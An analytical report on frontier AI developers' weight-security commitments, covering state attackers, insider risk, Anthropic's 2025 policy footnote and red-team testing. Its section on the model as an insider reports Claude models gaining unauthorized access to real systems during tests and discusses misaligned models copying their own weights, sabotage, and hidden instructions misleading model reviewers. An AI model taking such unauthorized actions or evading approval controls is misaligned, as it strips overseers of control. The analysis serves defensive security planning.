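- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations. It will delay development and release as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
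- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments for safety, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay its own work until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If it has strong evidence that a competitor has significantly improved on one of its safeguards, and it could do the same at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up. It won't necessarily delay anything.

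If Anthropic had a clear lead, it would again have to satisfy its own recommendations, which would restore a requirement close to SL4. Careful competitors would probably have a similar effect, but Anthropic promises only to match their overall risk reduction, so it might be able to offset weaker weight security with stronger protections elsewhere.

The most likely case may be that several companies are a few months apart and one has poor security or won't reveal how good its security is. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that every competitor is careful, so the stricter standard wouldn't apply and Anthropic wouldn't have to delay.

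These two commitments also don't cover models that could help create novel weapons but could not automate AI research, although Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for both capabilities. For these models, only the commitment about better safeguards could require Anthropic to improve its security. For example, if Google showed that it could reach SL4 at a reasonable cost, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to do the same. This commitment can only raise Anthropic's security, whereas Google's rule about matching similar models can justify weaker security than Google recommends.

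### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic made clear in version 3.1 of the policy that it can still slow down when the policy doesn't require it to. It did so in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted the time primarily to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

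Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company had separately paused the general release of new models to improve the filters that block misuse.

Amodei says leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice. Anthropic accepted it without waiting for its competitors, which suggests it can do more alone than its argument for the rewrite implied. Still, a short delay is much easier to accept than a promise to wait until security can stop a state, which might take years. A reader of StanislavKrym's post also wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway.

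Anthropic hopes other companies will follow its example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and argues that it works best when Anthropic leads. He rejects a complete halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing to stay ahead itself, and that the safety standards it wants them to copy are still inadequate.

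In the passage announcing the delay, Amodei said the aim was a higher security standard than the company then had, but did not name a RAND level or an attacker it should stop.

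## Should state attackers already be in scope?

Two former American security officials think AI companies should already be able to keep state attackers out. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied security at Anthropic and OpenAI, considers both companies "well below what you need" against a state as capable as China. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), thinks the companies could do much more and should be required to. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays both views from the Financial Times.

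Anthropic has moved partway toward the view that state attackers should be in scope. In 2024 it left targeted state attacks out of scope because it expected its models to add little to a state's power to do harm. In its August 2026 risk report, according to Faisal, it wrote that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough. It still called sophisticated insiders and states with novel attack chains out of scope, and added that no frontier developer could stop them yet. Anthropic's current inability to stop these attackers doesn't settle whether it ought to be able to.

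### Where the models stand

None of the three companies has announced that a model has reached a threshold at which its framework calls for security against states.

| Company | Threshold that calls for security against states | Company's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons (roughly SL4, recommended to the whole industry) | August 2026: not reached |
| Anthropic | Automated research (roughly SL4, recommended to the whole industry) | August 2026: not reached, but signs of acceleration |
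| Google | Automated AI research (SL4) | October 2026: no significant end-to-end acceleration |
| OpenAI | None | Newest models rated Critical for cybersecurity, with no attacker named |

Anthropic is less sure of its answers than the table suggests. Webull reports that Anthropic now acts as though its models can significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons, but does not think they can replace the scarce experts needed to make a novel one. According to the security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic attached substantial uncertainty to its "low" rating for novel weapons.

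Anthropic's evidence on automated research is getting weaker as its models improve. Its best task-based tests have saturated, so models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. By August, Anthropic had not yet seen research double in speed, though Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it saw signs of acceleration. METR had already found, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

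Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) highlights a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. Anthropic plans to use Model 2 only inside the company, so a state that wanted help with AI research would have more reason to steal Model 2 than to steal a model it could pay to use.

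By the companies' own criteria, state attackers can stay out of scope for now. To argue otherwise, the critics have to show that the thresholds miss something a state would want, or that companies shouldn't wait for a model to cross them.

### What states have tried

Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock-market listing that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it, and that it expected more such attempts. It also warned that state-backed actors might pressure its staff. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own employees.

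In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the companies had trained their own models on answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which does not require access to those models' weights.

Two incidents at OpenAI came closer to its secrets. A hacker reportedly got into the company's internal messaging system in 2023, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a "sophisticated recording device" in one of its San Francisco offices, which led to an employee's arrest, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Recorded conversations may help a thief plan, but they do not contain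 a model's weights.

None of these incidents is a known theft of weights by a state. This is only slightly reassuring, because a skilled intruder may leave no trace and a company that detects a break-in may not disclose it. Anthropic also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow. According to rud.is's summary of its reasoning, tighter checks on customers and better defenses against distillation make it harder to get a model's abilities in other ways, so theft becomes relatively more attractive.

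### What a state would gain

The critics have a much stronger case on hacking than on weapons. They can accept most of what Anthropic said about weapons, since a government with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps science graduates.

In November 2025 Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, according to its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), it had found the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. State hackers therefore find these models useful even when Anthropic can filter their requests, study their methods and close their accounts. With a stolen copy, they could work without interruption, and Anthropic would learn nothing about their targets.

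Encryption is a clearer example. On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. According to Faisal, the agency also said that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. An intelligence agency may have held an archive of intercepted diplomatic cables for years, and it might be able to read them if it stole a model that could repeat those discoveries. A terrorist group is unlikely to have such an archive.

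Yet no company's framework requires security against states because a model is good at hacking. Google recommends only its level 2+ for such a model, and OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers to stop. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. Mowshowitz finds this odd, although he understands the view that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to need one.

The best reply is that a state could get nearly the same help without stealing anything. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some researchers thought much of what Anthropic's Mythos could do might already be possible with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can download. They pointed to work by the security company AISLE on several of the vulnerabilities involved. Anthropic observes that free software such as PentAGI reproduces much of the tooling for automated attacks.

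That reply may be right for routine hacking. But a small model that can match a large one on several known flaws may still be unable to find and combine new ones in a well-defended system, as Astra did. To test this, a developer could give one team of professional hackers a frontier model without safeguards, give an equally skilled team the best downloadable model, and count the well-defended systems each team broke into within a month. If the results were close, stealing the frontier model would give attackers little extra, and Google's lower level would look sensible. If the first team did far better, it would be hard to justify leaving states out of scope for models like Astra.

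A state could also use a stolen model for AI research, building better models and wiping out the developer's lead. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argues that the developer would then be unable to give much priority to safety without a less careful competitor overtaking it. Losing that lead time would be harmful even if the state never attacked anyone.

Google answers that the weights are only part of what speeds up research, since a company's workflows matter too. A developer can test this by giving outside researchers the weights without its internal tools and measuring how much faster they work. If they speed up almost as much as the developer's own staff, a thief would get most of the benefit from the weights alone.

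### If a state's copy gets out

Even if a framework leaves states out because they gain little from a model, the developer still has reason to guard against theft by a state. Suppose an intelligence agency steals a model that can help a science graduate make a biological weapon. The agency has no use for that ability, but a terrorist might get hold of the agency's copy. Anthropic already treats its models as having this ability, so the argument applies today.

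*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, written while Anthropic's old list of attackers was still in force, applies a version of this argument to criminals. Its author thought SL3 was appropriate for the models of the time because criminals might steal the weights and publish them or otherwise let them spread.

The argument is harder to extend to states. An agency that has gone to great trouble to steal a model has good reasons to keep it to itself. If it published the model, it would lose its advantage, reveal the theft and help terrorists, who might attack its own country or start an epidemic elsewhere that would spread there.

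A state that steals a model may lose control of it, as the NSA did with some of its hacking tools. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published those tools, and other attackers soon built one of them into WannaCry, malware that disabled computers around the world. A state might also give a stolen model to a friendly militia, or to a domestic company that later releases a model built on it.

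The argument therefore depends on both the chance that an attacker steals the model and the chance that the stolen copy then reaches terrorists. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 30 percent chance of stealing a certain model and that one in ten copies stolen by states eventually reaches terrorists. The state then adds 3 percentage points to the chance that terrorists get the model. A gang with only a 5 percent chance of stealing it adds nearly 5 points if it is almost certain to sell what it steals. On those numbers, a developer that cared only about terrorists should deal with the gang first. If half of the states' copies reached terrorists, the state would add 15 points and would be a much bigger problem than the gang.

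Nobody has a good estimate of how often states lose what they steal. Intelligence agencies know more than the public about how stolen tools and documents have spread, and Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments with AI companies. If evidence showed that states usually keep such material to themselves, this argument would support only SL3. One confirmed case of a state passing a stolen model to a proxy would greatly strengthen the critics' case.

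Developers can also reply that a state will just steal from another company. Anthropic and OpenAI are both reportedly at or just below SL3, though Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. If both companies are equally exposed and have similar models, securing one mainly changes which company's model is stolen. This reply fails when one company has something the others lack, as in August, when a thief who wanted Model 2 could not have got it from OpenAI.

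### The years it takes to build

Much of the security that stops states depends on buildings, hardware and people, which a company cannot put in place within a week of its model crossing a threshold. The May 2026 draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* focuses on the measures that take longest, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware, and warns that companies must start now to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. AI Lab Watch thinks finishing the work in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says the research and development could take up to five years.

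Anthropic forecasts that its models might automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If security against states takes two years and the company begins only when a model crosses the threshold, it would finish in early 2029. Until then, it would hold a model that, by its own recommendation to the industry, needs protection from states. To be ready by early 2027, it would have had to begin in early 2025.

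These figures are for SL5. SL4 should take less time, but it is unclear how much less. RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would require government help. SL5's difficulty is a poor reason to give up on SL4, which is designed to defend against states' more routine operations. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that a company's level of security matters even if the company cannot withstand the best attackers.

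The main objection to stronger security is that it could slow the development of models. Rosen herself says so, because it would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can reach. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, makes the same point about a company that acts alone, and adds that it may have little financial reason to try. If thieves copy its model and the public never finds out, the country may suffer while the company loses no money. *Implications of the AI security gap* warns that the restrictions would slow safety research too, which makes them harder to defend on safety grounds.

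But most of that lost research time comes from working under the restrictions, and the argument about lead time is only a reason to prepare. A company can build a secure data center, order the hardware and hire the specialists while its researchers keep working as they do now. It would spend a lot of money, perhaps wasting some of it, but would lose little research time until it moved people into the new environment. AI Lab Watch, which did not think such strong security was necessary yet, recommended this approach. It also suggested postponing any work that AI models will soon do faster.

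So lead time does little to show that today's models need SL4, but it is a strong reason to set a date for starting to build it. Google's framework does not specify when that work should begin. Anthropic has at least started, by prototyping work under extreme security.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much productivity the company's workloads lost in that prototype, a number nobody outside the company has seen. Publishing it would do more to settle the dispute than another round of estimates. The other missing information is an itemized schedule for reaching SL4. If that would take six months, a company could reasonably wait for clearer signs from its models, but if it would take two years, Anthropic is already late by its own forecast.

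Some critics don't want companies to carry this burden alone. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says that only SL5 could assure safety, but that even a careful company shouldn't adopt it unilaterally, partly because less careful ones would rush it. Brundage suggests that companies could lower the cost by investing in research together. A later RAND report sketches several arrangements, including standards that the government enforces on high-risk developers, a federal program that approves companies to supply the government, and an industry body that certifies its members. Each would spread the cost that discourages companies from acting alone.

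### What a thief keeps

A developer can fix a mistake in its own service. According to rud.is, Anthropic let about 50,000 people working for its data suppliers use its models from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The fault also turned off the logs of what those filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. It could not have searched transcripts or restored the filters if the same people had been running stolen copies.

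A theft also makes mistakes in testing permanent. People keep finding better ways to use a model after its developer has finished training it, by giving it new tools or training it further, and a thief can use these methods too. A model that Anthropic correctly judged in August to be below the threshold for novel weapons might cross it a year later on a thief's computers. This is a reason to protect a model according to what it may become able to do, with some margin, especially when the developer admits to substantial uncertainty about what it can do today.

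A theft of weights cannot be undone, but stolen weights lose their value quickly. Models with freely available weights trail the leading private ones by months, and rud.is considers one of them, GLM 5.3, as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. If that is right, someone who had stolen Mythos 5 would now have little that they couldn't download.

The harm a stolen model can do before it is out of date depends on how the thief uses it. Suppose everyone has access to an equally capable model six months after the theft. Someone who wants to make a known pathogen gets help six months early, which is dangerous, but the theft adds no further risk after that. An intelligence agency could spend those six months breaking into foreign ministries and hiding ways back in, and it would keep what it found. If the stolen model doubled the pace of AI research, the thief would make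 a year's progress in six months and could continue with the better models it had built, so it would hardly matter that the stolen one was out of date.

Each time developers test a new model for dangerous abilities, they could run the same tests on the best freely available model, with its safeguards removed, and publish how many months it trails the new one in weapons, hacking and AI research. If the gap were two or three months in all three, it would matter little that a theft can't be undone. A gap of a year in hacking or AI research would give a state plenty of time to use what it had stolen.

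## Should insiders be in scope?

An employee who already works with a model's weights can try to take them without finding a zero-day or devising an attack chain. In May 2025, eight days before first applying its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required the company to stop the employees with the best opportunity to steal the weights.

### The footnote of May 2025

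Anthropic's list of in-scope attackers included "internal employees," but a footnote limited the phrase. In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The standard therefore covered less sophisticated insiders working for a government, as well as a researcher who wanted to sell the weights to a rival company, however much access she had.

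Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, added a footnote that limited the company's promised controls to "basic" insider risk. The footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, even unskilled ones. Anthropic described the change as "a minor revision" on its web page of policy updates.

The footnote distinguishes basic from sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill. A basic insider has neither standing nor temporary access to "systems that process model weights." A sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access. An expert hacker who works in the accounts department and has no such access is therefore a basic insider.

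The part about governments changed little, because the main text already excluded states that target Anthropic through "insider compromise," although the old footnote was narrower. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders was new, and it applied to people with no connection to any government.

Anthropic did not say which systems "process" weights. They could be a few closely guarded servers, or every machine on which staff train or run a model without going through a restricted interface. The broader reading might put much of the technical staff out of scope. The two definitions also overlap. An engineer who is allowed to request access but hasn't done so is a basic insider because she has no access today, and a sophisticated insider because she can ask for it.

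| Person | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker with no access | In scope | In scope |
| Researcher with standing access | In scope, unless a highly sophisticated agent of a state | Out of scope |
| Engineer who can request access | In scope, with the same exception | Probably out of scope, though she also fits the definition of a basic insider |
| Employee who takes a bribe | In scope if a gang or company pays; unclear if a state does | Out of scope if a state pays, or if the employee has access or can request it |
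| Cloud provider's administrator | Unclear | Disputed |

Anthropic's standard covers criminal gangs but excludes some insiders, and Anthropic doesn't say which rule applies when a gang bribes a researcher. The table is based on the assumption that the exclusion applies. If it does, a gang can get around the standard by paying an employee, which RAND's experts thought would probably work. Otherwise, Anthropic has to guard against the bribed researcher.

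A gang might also steal the researcher's login without her knowledge. Critics doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organized crime if it wasn't protected against the researcher herself, since hackers routinely take over employees' accounts. But Anthropic could stop the hacker without being able to stop her. A hacker who has her password still lacks her physical security key, and a colleague who receives an odd request can phone her to check. A researcher who intends to steal has the key and can give the colleague a plausible reason. Still, some defenses work against both, such as a low limit on outgoing data, and Anthropic has less reason to strengthen them if it only has to stop the hacker.

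The critics also thought the change would make it harder for staff to hold the company to its commitment. An engineer can judge her employer's security by working out how she would steal the weights. Finding an easy method would have been evidence that Anthropic was failing its standard under the old footnote, but might not be under the new one.

### Jailbreaks and theft

Anthropic gave one reason for each of the two capability thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For weapons, it argued that the danger comes from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this. A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past a model's refusals and the filters around it. Anthropic added that relatively few employees could steal a model, so these employees do not significantly affect the risk.

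The comparison with jailbreaks is about theft in general, so it would apply equally to criminal gangs, which Anthropic kept in scope. Only the point about numbers distinguishes employees from other thieves.

It also fits poorly with what the company wrote elsewhere that month. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic warned that stolen weights would give a thief "persistent and unfettered access," which would allow the long series of exchanges that the company considered most dangerous. According to the same report, some jailbreaks make the model much less capable, and Anthropic aimed to strengthen its filters against new ones within days or weeks. A stolen copy has neither drawback for an attacker, and if one thief posts it online, many people can use it.

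Whether the risk from insiders is small enough to ignore depends on how many people have access. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 1 percent with 100 such people and about 22 percent with 2,500. Both totals are within the range of estimates in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Oliver Habryka and people he asked had expected the footnote to exclude 50 to 100 people, but he thought Anthropic's reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000, including staff at cloud companies. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorized access. Anthropic could settle this by publishing a rough count.

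The argument is stronger than these objections suggest, because few employees who steal a model would want to help terrorists. Someone who sells the weights to a rival company expects the rival to keep them private. Karnofsky also pointed out that Anthropic has commercial reasons to keep the group with access small and well vetted. Even some critics of the change sympathized with this reasoning when it came to weapons. But the argument gets weaker as defenses against jailbreaks improve. By August 2026, Anthropic expected that closing other routes to a model's abilities would make theft more attractive.

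### Sabotage and theft

The other threshold, AI R&D-4, concerned models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic wrote that the dangers at this threshold involve AI systems sabotaging the company from within and "generally do not depend on model weight theft."

This reason undermines the policy it was meant to explain. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic required the ASL-3 Security Standard, which exists to prevent the theft of weights. It is unclear why the threshold needs that standard unless theft is a danger, in which case the people who can reach the weights most easily should matter a great deal.

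Critics thought theft was dangerous because a careless or hostile developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. A model that can do a junior researcher's job works faster and more cheaply than a person, and is probably far better than people at some tasks. ASL-3, which did not have to stop a bribed researcher, also had to suffice until a model reached the next threshold, AI R&D-5, where AI progress would be accelerating dramatically. A model just short of that threshold would be very valuable to a rival.

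The problem stayed theoretical during the nine months version 2.2 was in force. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, and it replaced the policy two weeks later. In practice, the exclusion depended on the argument about weapons while version 2.2 applied.

### The timing

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security once the company could not show that a model was safely below the threshold. Critics therefore suspected that the defenses Anthropic had ready for Claude Opus 4 met the new wording but not the old. If so, Anthropic might have breached its policy before May 14, or changed it to avoid a breach.

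The critics acknowledged that there were innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. Or it might not have concluded until after the policy changed that it couldn't rule out the threshold, though this would mean it decided in the last eight days before release.

Another possibility is that Anthropic noticed the problem with the footnote during the early preparations for ASL-3 described in its *Activating ASL3 Protections*. A team doing that work would have had to decide exactly which employees the footnote covered, and might have found the old answer too demanding. That would explain the timing without a breach, but it would also mean that Anthropic relaxed a promise when it had to keep it.

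In its changelog, Anthropic gives its reasons for the new scope but doesn't discuss the timing. The date when Anthropic first concluded that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold would show whether the old footnote ever applied to the model.

The newsletter Obsolete criticized the same release more broadly. Its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of releasing a model it had classified as risky without meeting requirements it had promised to meet.

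### The cloud provider's administrator

In November 2025, Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about whether ASL-3 had to stop a theft ordered by executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which host Claude. Habryka said it did because the thieves would be corporate spies, while Karnofsky said they would be insiders, whom the new footnote excluded. According to Habryka, Jason Clinton of Anthropic gave much the same answer as Karnofsky by email. On that reading, the footnote exempts Anthropic from stopping the corporate spies who are physically closest to its weights.

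The argument was about who counts as an insider. Karnofsky cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that he thought supported including anyone with authorized access. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* has a fuller copy of the discussion, which also covered RAND's usage. RAND gives company employees as an example of insiders, which suggests there are other kinds, but it almost always uses the word to mean employees.

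Anthropic's text supports Habryka's reading, since the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees" and the policy deals with partners' data centers under a separate heading. Habryka was 75 percent confident that a neutral third party would agree with him. Karnofsky remained unconvinced but wasn't sure of his own reading either.

Karnofsky's more important concession was that, even after asking around, he did not know why the policy referred to access to systems that process the weights. He had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves. On his narrower reading, a data-center manager who can walk up to a server but isn't authorized to access the weights is not a sophisticated insider. Habryka concluded that Anthropic therefore had to stop that manager and probably couldn't. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite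 difficult to get the weights out, but said he wasn't confident.

Another participant defended the cloud companies by pointing to Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that no employee, whatever their privileges, can access customers' data. The security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. He also cited an Anthropic paper on what data centers would need to resist such attacks, and said most of those measures were not yet standard practice.

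Both points can be right, because they concern different attackers. An administrator acting alone, using ordinary tools and with colleagues nearby, would probably fail against a system like Nitro. A team of hardware specialists would have a much better chance if an executive gave them a server, a private room and several weeks.

Habryka suggested three fixes, in order of preference: an explicit exemption for the major cloud companies, a different word for the people Anthropic wanted to exclude, or at least a clear definition of "insider." Anthropic instead dropped the list of attackers in its February 2026 rewrite. It still called sophisticated insiders out of scope in its August 2026 risk report, so who counts as an insider still matters even though the footnote is gone.

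### What insiders have done

The best-known insider case at an AI developer involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Over roughly a year from May 2022, he copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. According to prosecutors, he pasted the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets.

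Ding did not take model weights, and his method of pasting material into a note-taking program would hardly have worked for terabytes of weights. His case is good evidence that an employee may try to steal an AI developer's secrets and can go unnoticed for a long time, but weaker evidence that the same employee could remove something as large as a model.

Ding would also be hard to classify under Anthropic's footnote. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government recruited him. Anthropic never defined "state-compromised," so it is unclear whether the term covers someone who steals on his own initiative in the hope that a state will reward him.

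States recruit employees of technology companies. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former manager at Twitter, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had accepted a luxury watch and other payments in connection with information about users who criticized the Saudi government. A state might pay far more for a leading AI model.

Other insiders want to start or join a rival business. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project before he left to found his own company, and in 2020 he pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. Someone like him has no interest in weapons, so he matters little under Anthropic's first reason, but he might well want a model that speeds up AI research.

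Insiders can also misuse a model without stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model, and used it for purposes outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

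Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip in April 2026, after the route had been open for several weeks. The contractors took no weights and didn't need to, because they could already use the model without its main safeguards. Their case shows that limiting who can reach the weights does not limit who can misuse a model. It also suggests that Anthropic is poor at noticing insiders, including the basic insiders it had always promised to guard against.

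### How the companies treat insiders now

Google lists insiders among the people its security level 2+ addresses, and it does not exclude those with access to the weights. But it treats misuse separately and considers baseline controls enough for insiders who misuse a model. An employee who asks an internal model for help with a cyberattack doesn't need to copy the weights, so measures against theft would not stop him. The contractors who used Mythos Preview are a reason to doubt that baseline controls would always prevent such misuse.

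OpenAI's screening and monitoring of staff do not exempt people with access, so on paper they cover the researcher whom Anthropic left out. But if she or a gang stole the weights, the theft would not show that OpenAI had broken a promise.

Anthropic now makes the most demanding statement about insiders, though only as a recommendation to the industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that once models can automate the work of large research teams, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with "maximal levels of access" could not use the models to do significantly more catastrophic harm. The recommendation covers theft, misuse of internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, and secret changes to a model. Anthropic expects developers to need controls on everyone, including the chief executive.

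This does not contradict the 2025 footnote, because it concerns much more capable models. But for models that could help create novel weapons, Anthropic recommends security against well-resourced attackers without mentioning insiders. An attacker with millions of dollars could bribe a researcher, so a developer could hardly meet that recommendation while ignoring insiders.

Controls on a chief executive are also hard to build. If an engineer must approve the executive's request for the weights, the executive can pressure the engineer or appoint a more compliant one. The approval would need to come from someone the executive can't dismiss, such as an officer who answers to the board, and the software would have to block access without it. Anthropic doesn't describe such an arrangement.

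In its own plans, Anthropic relies more on monitoring, mainly by using AI to search its records of AI development. It has also begun to restrict information within the company. Since July 2026, it has had to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Before then, all staff with regular clearance received them. Sharing the reports with fewer people makes a leak less likely but leaves fewer employees able to notice that a report is wrong.

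In October 2024, Anthropic planned to remove "persistent, high-privilege access" to model weights and give researchers tools that did not let them reach the weights directly. This might have made the footnote unnecessary. If the plan had fully succeeded, few people would have had standing access, and anyone requesting access would have needed a colleague's approval. Anthropic could then have promised that no employee acting alone could steal the weights, and excluded only groups of employees working together. It could test such a promise by giving a member of its security team a researcher's normal permissions and asking them to try to copy the weights.

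### The model as an insider

AI models increasingly write code, run experiments and operate inside a company's systems, which is the work that employees are given access to do. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that misaligned models, whose goals differ from what their developers or users intended, can pose the same risks as human staff. The paper is about government agencies, and it says their insider-threat programs have yet to adapt.

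The paper uses a definition of insider risk in which people harm security by using their authorized access "wittingly or unwittingly." Models could do either. A misaligned model might copy its own weights to a computer outside the company, and a well-behaved one might do the same because an outsider hid instructions in a document it read.

Anthropic explicitly takes this view and plans to search its records for worrying behavior by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves." It has a separate threshold for models that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly sabotage efforts to prevent a later catastrophe. For models that meet this threshold, it recommends that developers restrict what they can reach, review their code, monitor them and test whether they tend to deceive people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) also discusses sabotage before any other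 danger. Google likewise considers that a model might try to copy its own weights, and OpenAI has strengthened the isolation of its models after some of them escaped it.

Models have already gone beyond what their developers authorized. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The models could reach the internet because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online during a cybersecurity test in which it had internet access.

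Anthropic had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking for these tests, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often such behavior would occur in ordinary use. The statement also did not report any attempt to steal weights. But the models did break into systems without authorization, which is the kind of behavior insider controls are meant to catch.

Some of those controls transfer well from people to models. A company can give a model only the permissions it needs, limit how much data it can send and record everything it does. It can also test a model thousands of times in invented situations, which it can't do with an employee. Background checks are useless for models, however, and the threat of dismissal or prison can't deter them.

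Requiring a second person's approval works because two employees are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way at the same time. But two copies of one model have the same training, so they may have the same flaw. If one copy submits a request to move the weights and another reviews it, a hidden instruction that misleads the first may also mislead the second. In 2025, Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes but still required a person to authorize access to the weights. As models take over more of this work, developers will need a human, or at least a differently trained model, to give the second approval if they want to keep its benefit.

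## Can outsiders tell whether the stated attacker would be stopped?

If a company promises to stop a named attacker, outsiders can hold it to that promise, which they can't do with a promise of "appropriate" security. But a theft would not reliably show them whether the company can keep its promise, because the company might not notice the theft, might not disclose it, or might blame a state that it had never promised to stop. Finding out before a theft requires someone to attack the company deliberately as a test.

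### What a real test would need

A company can test its promise to stop criminal gangs by hiring a red team from a security firm to attack it. A useful test starts with a description of the gang, such as RAND's OC3 class of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The company must also decide what access the team starts with, because strangers on the internet face different obstacles from a researcher who opens the weights every day. It then hires a team of that strength, decides in advance what counts as passing, and shows the result to someone with no stake in it.

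The pass mark is hard to set because a few failed attempts prove little. Suppose the company wants a gang to have less than a 20 percent chance of success. If the true chance is exactly 20 percent, three independent attempts will all fail about half the time. It would take 14 failures in a row to be 95 percent confident that the chance is below 20 percent. At RAND's top budget for a gang, those attempts could cost $14 million.

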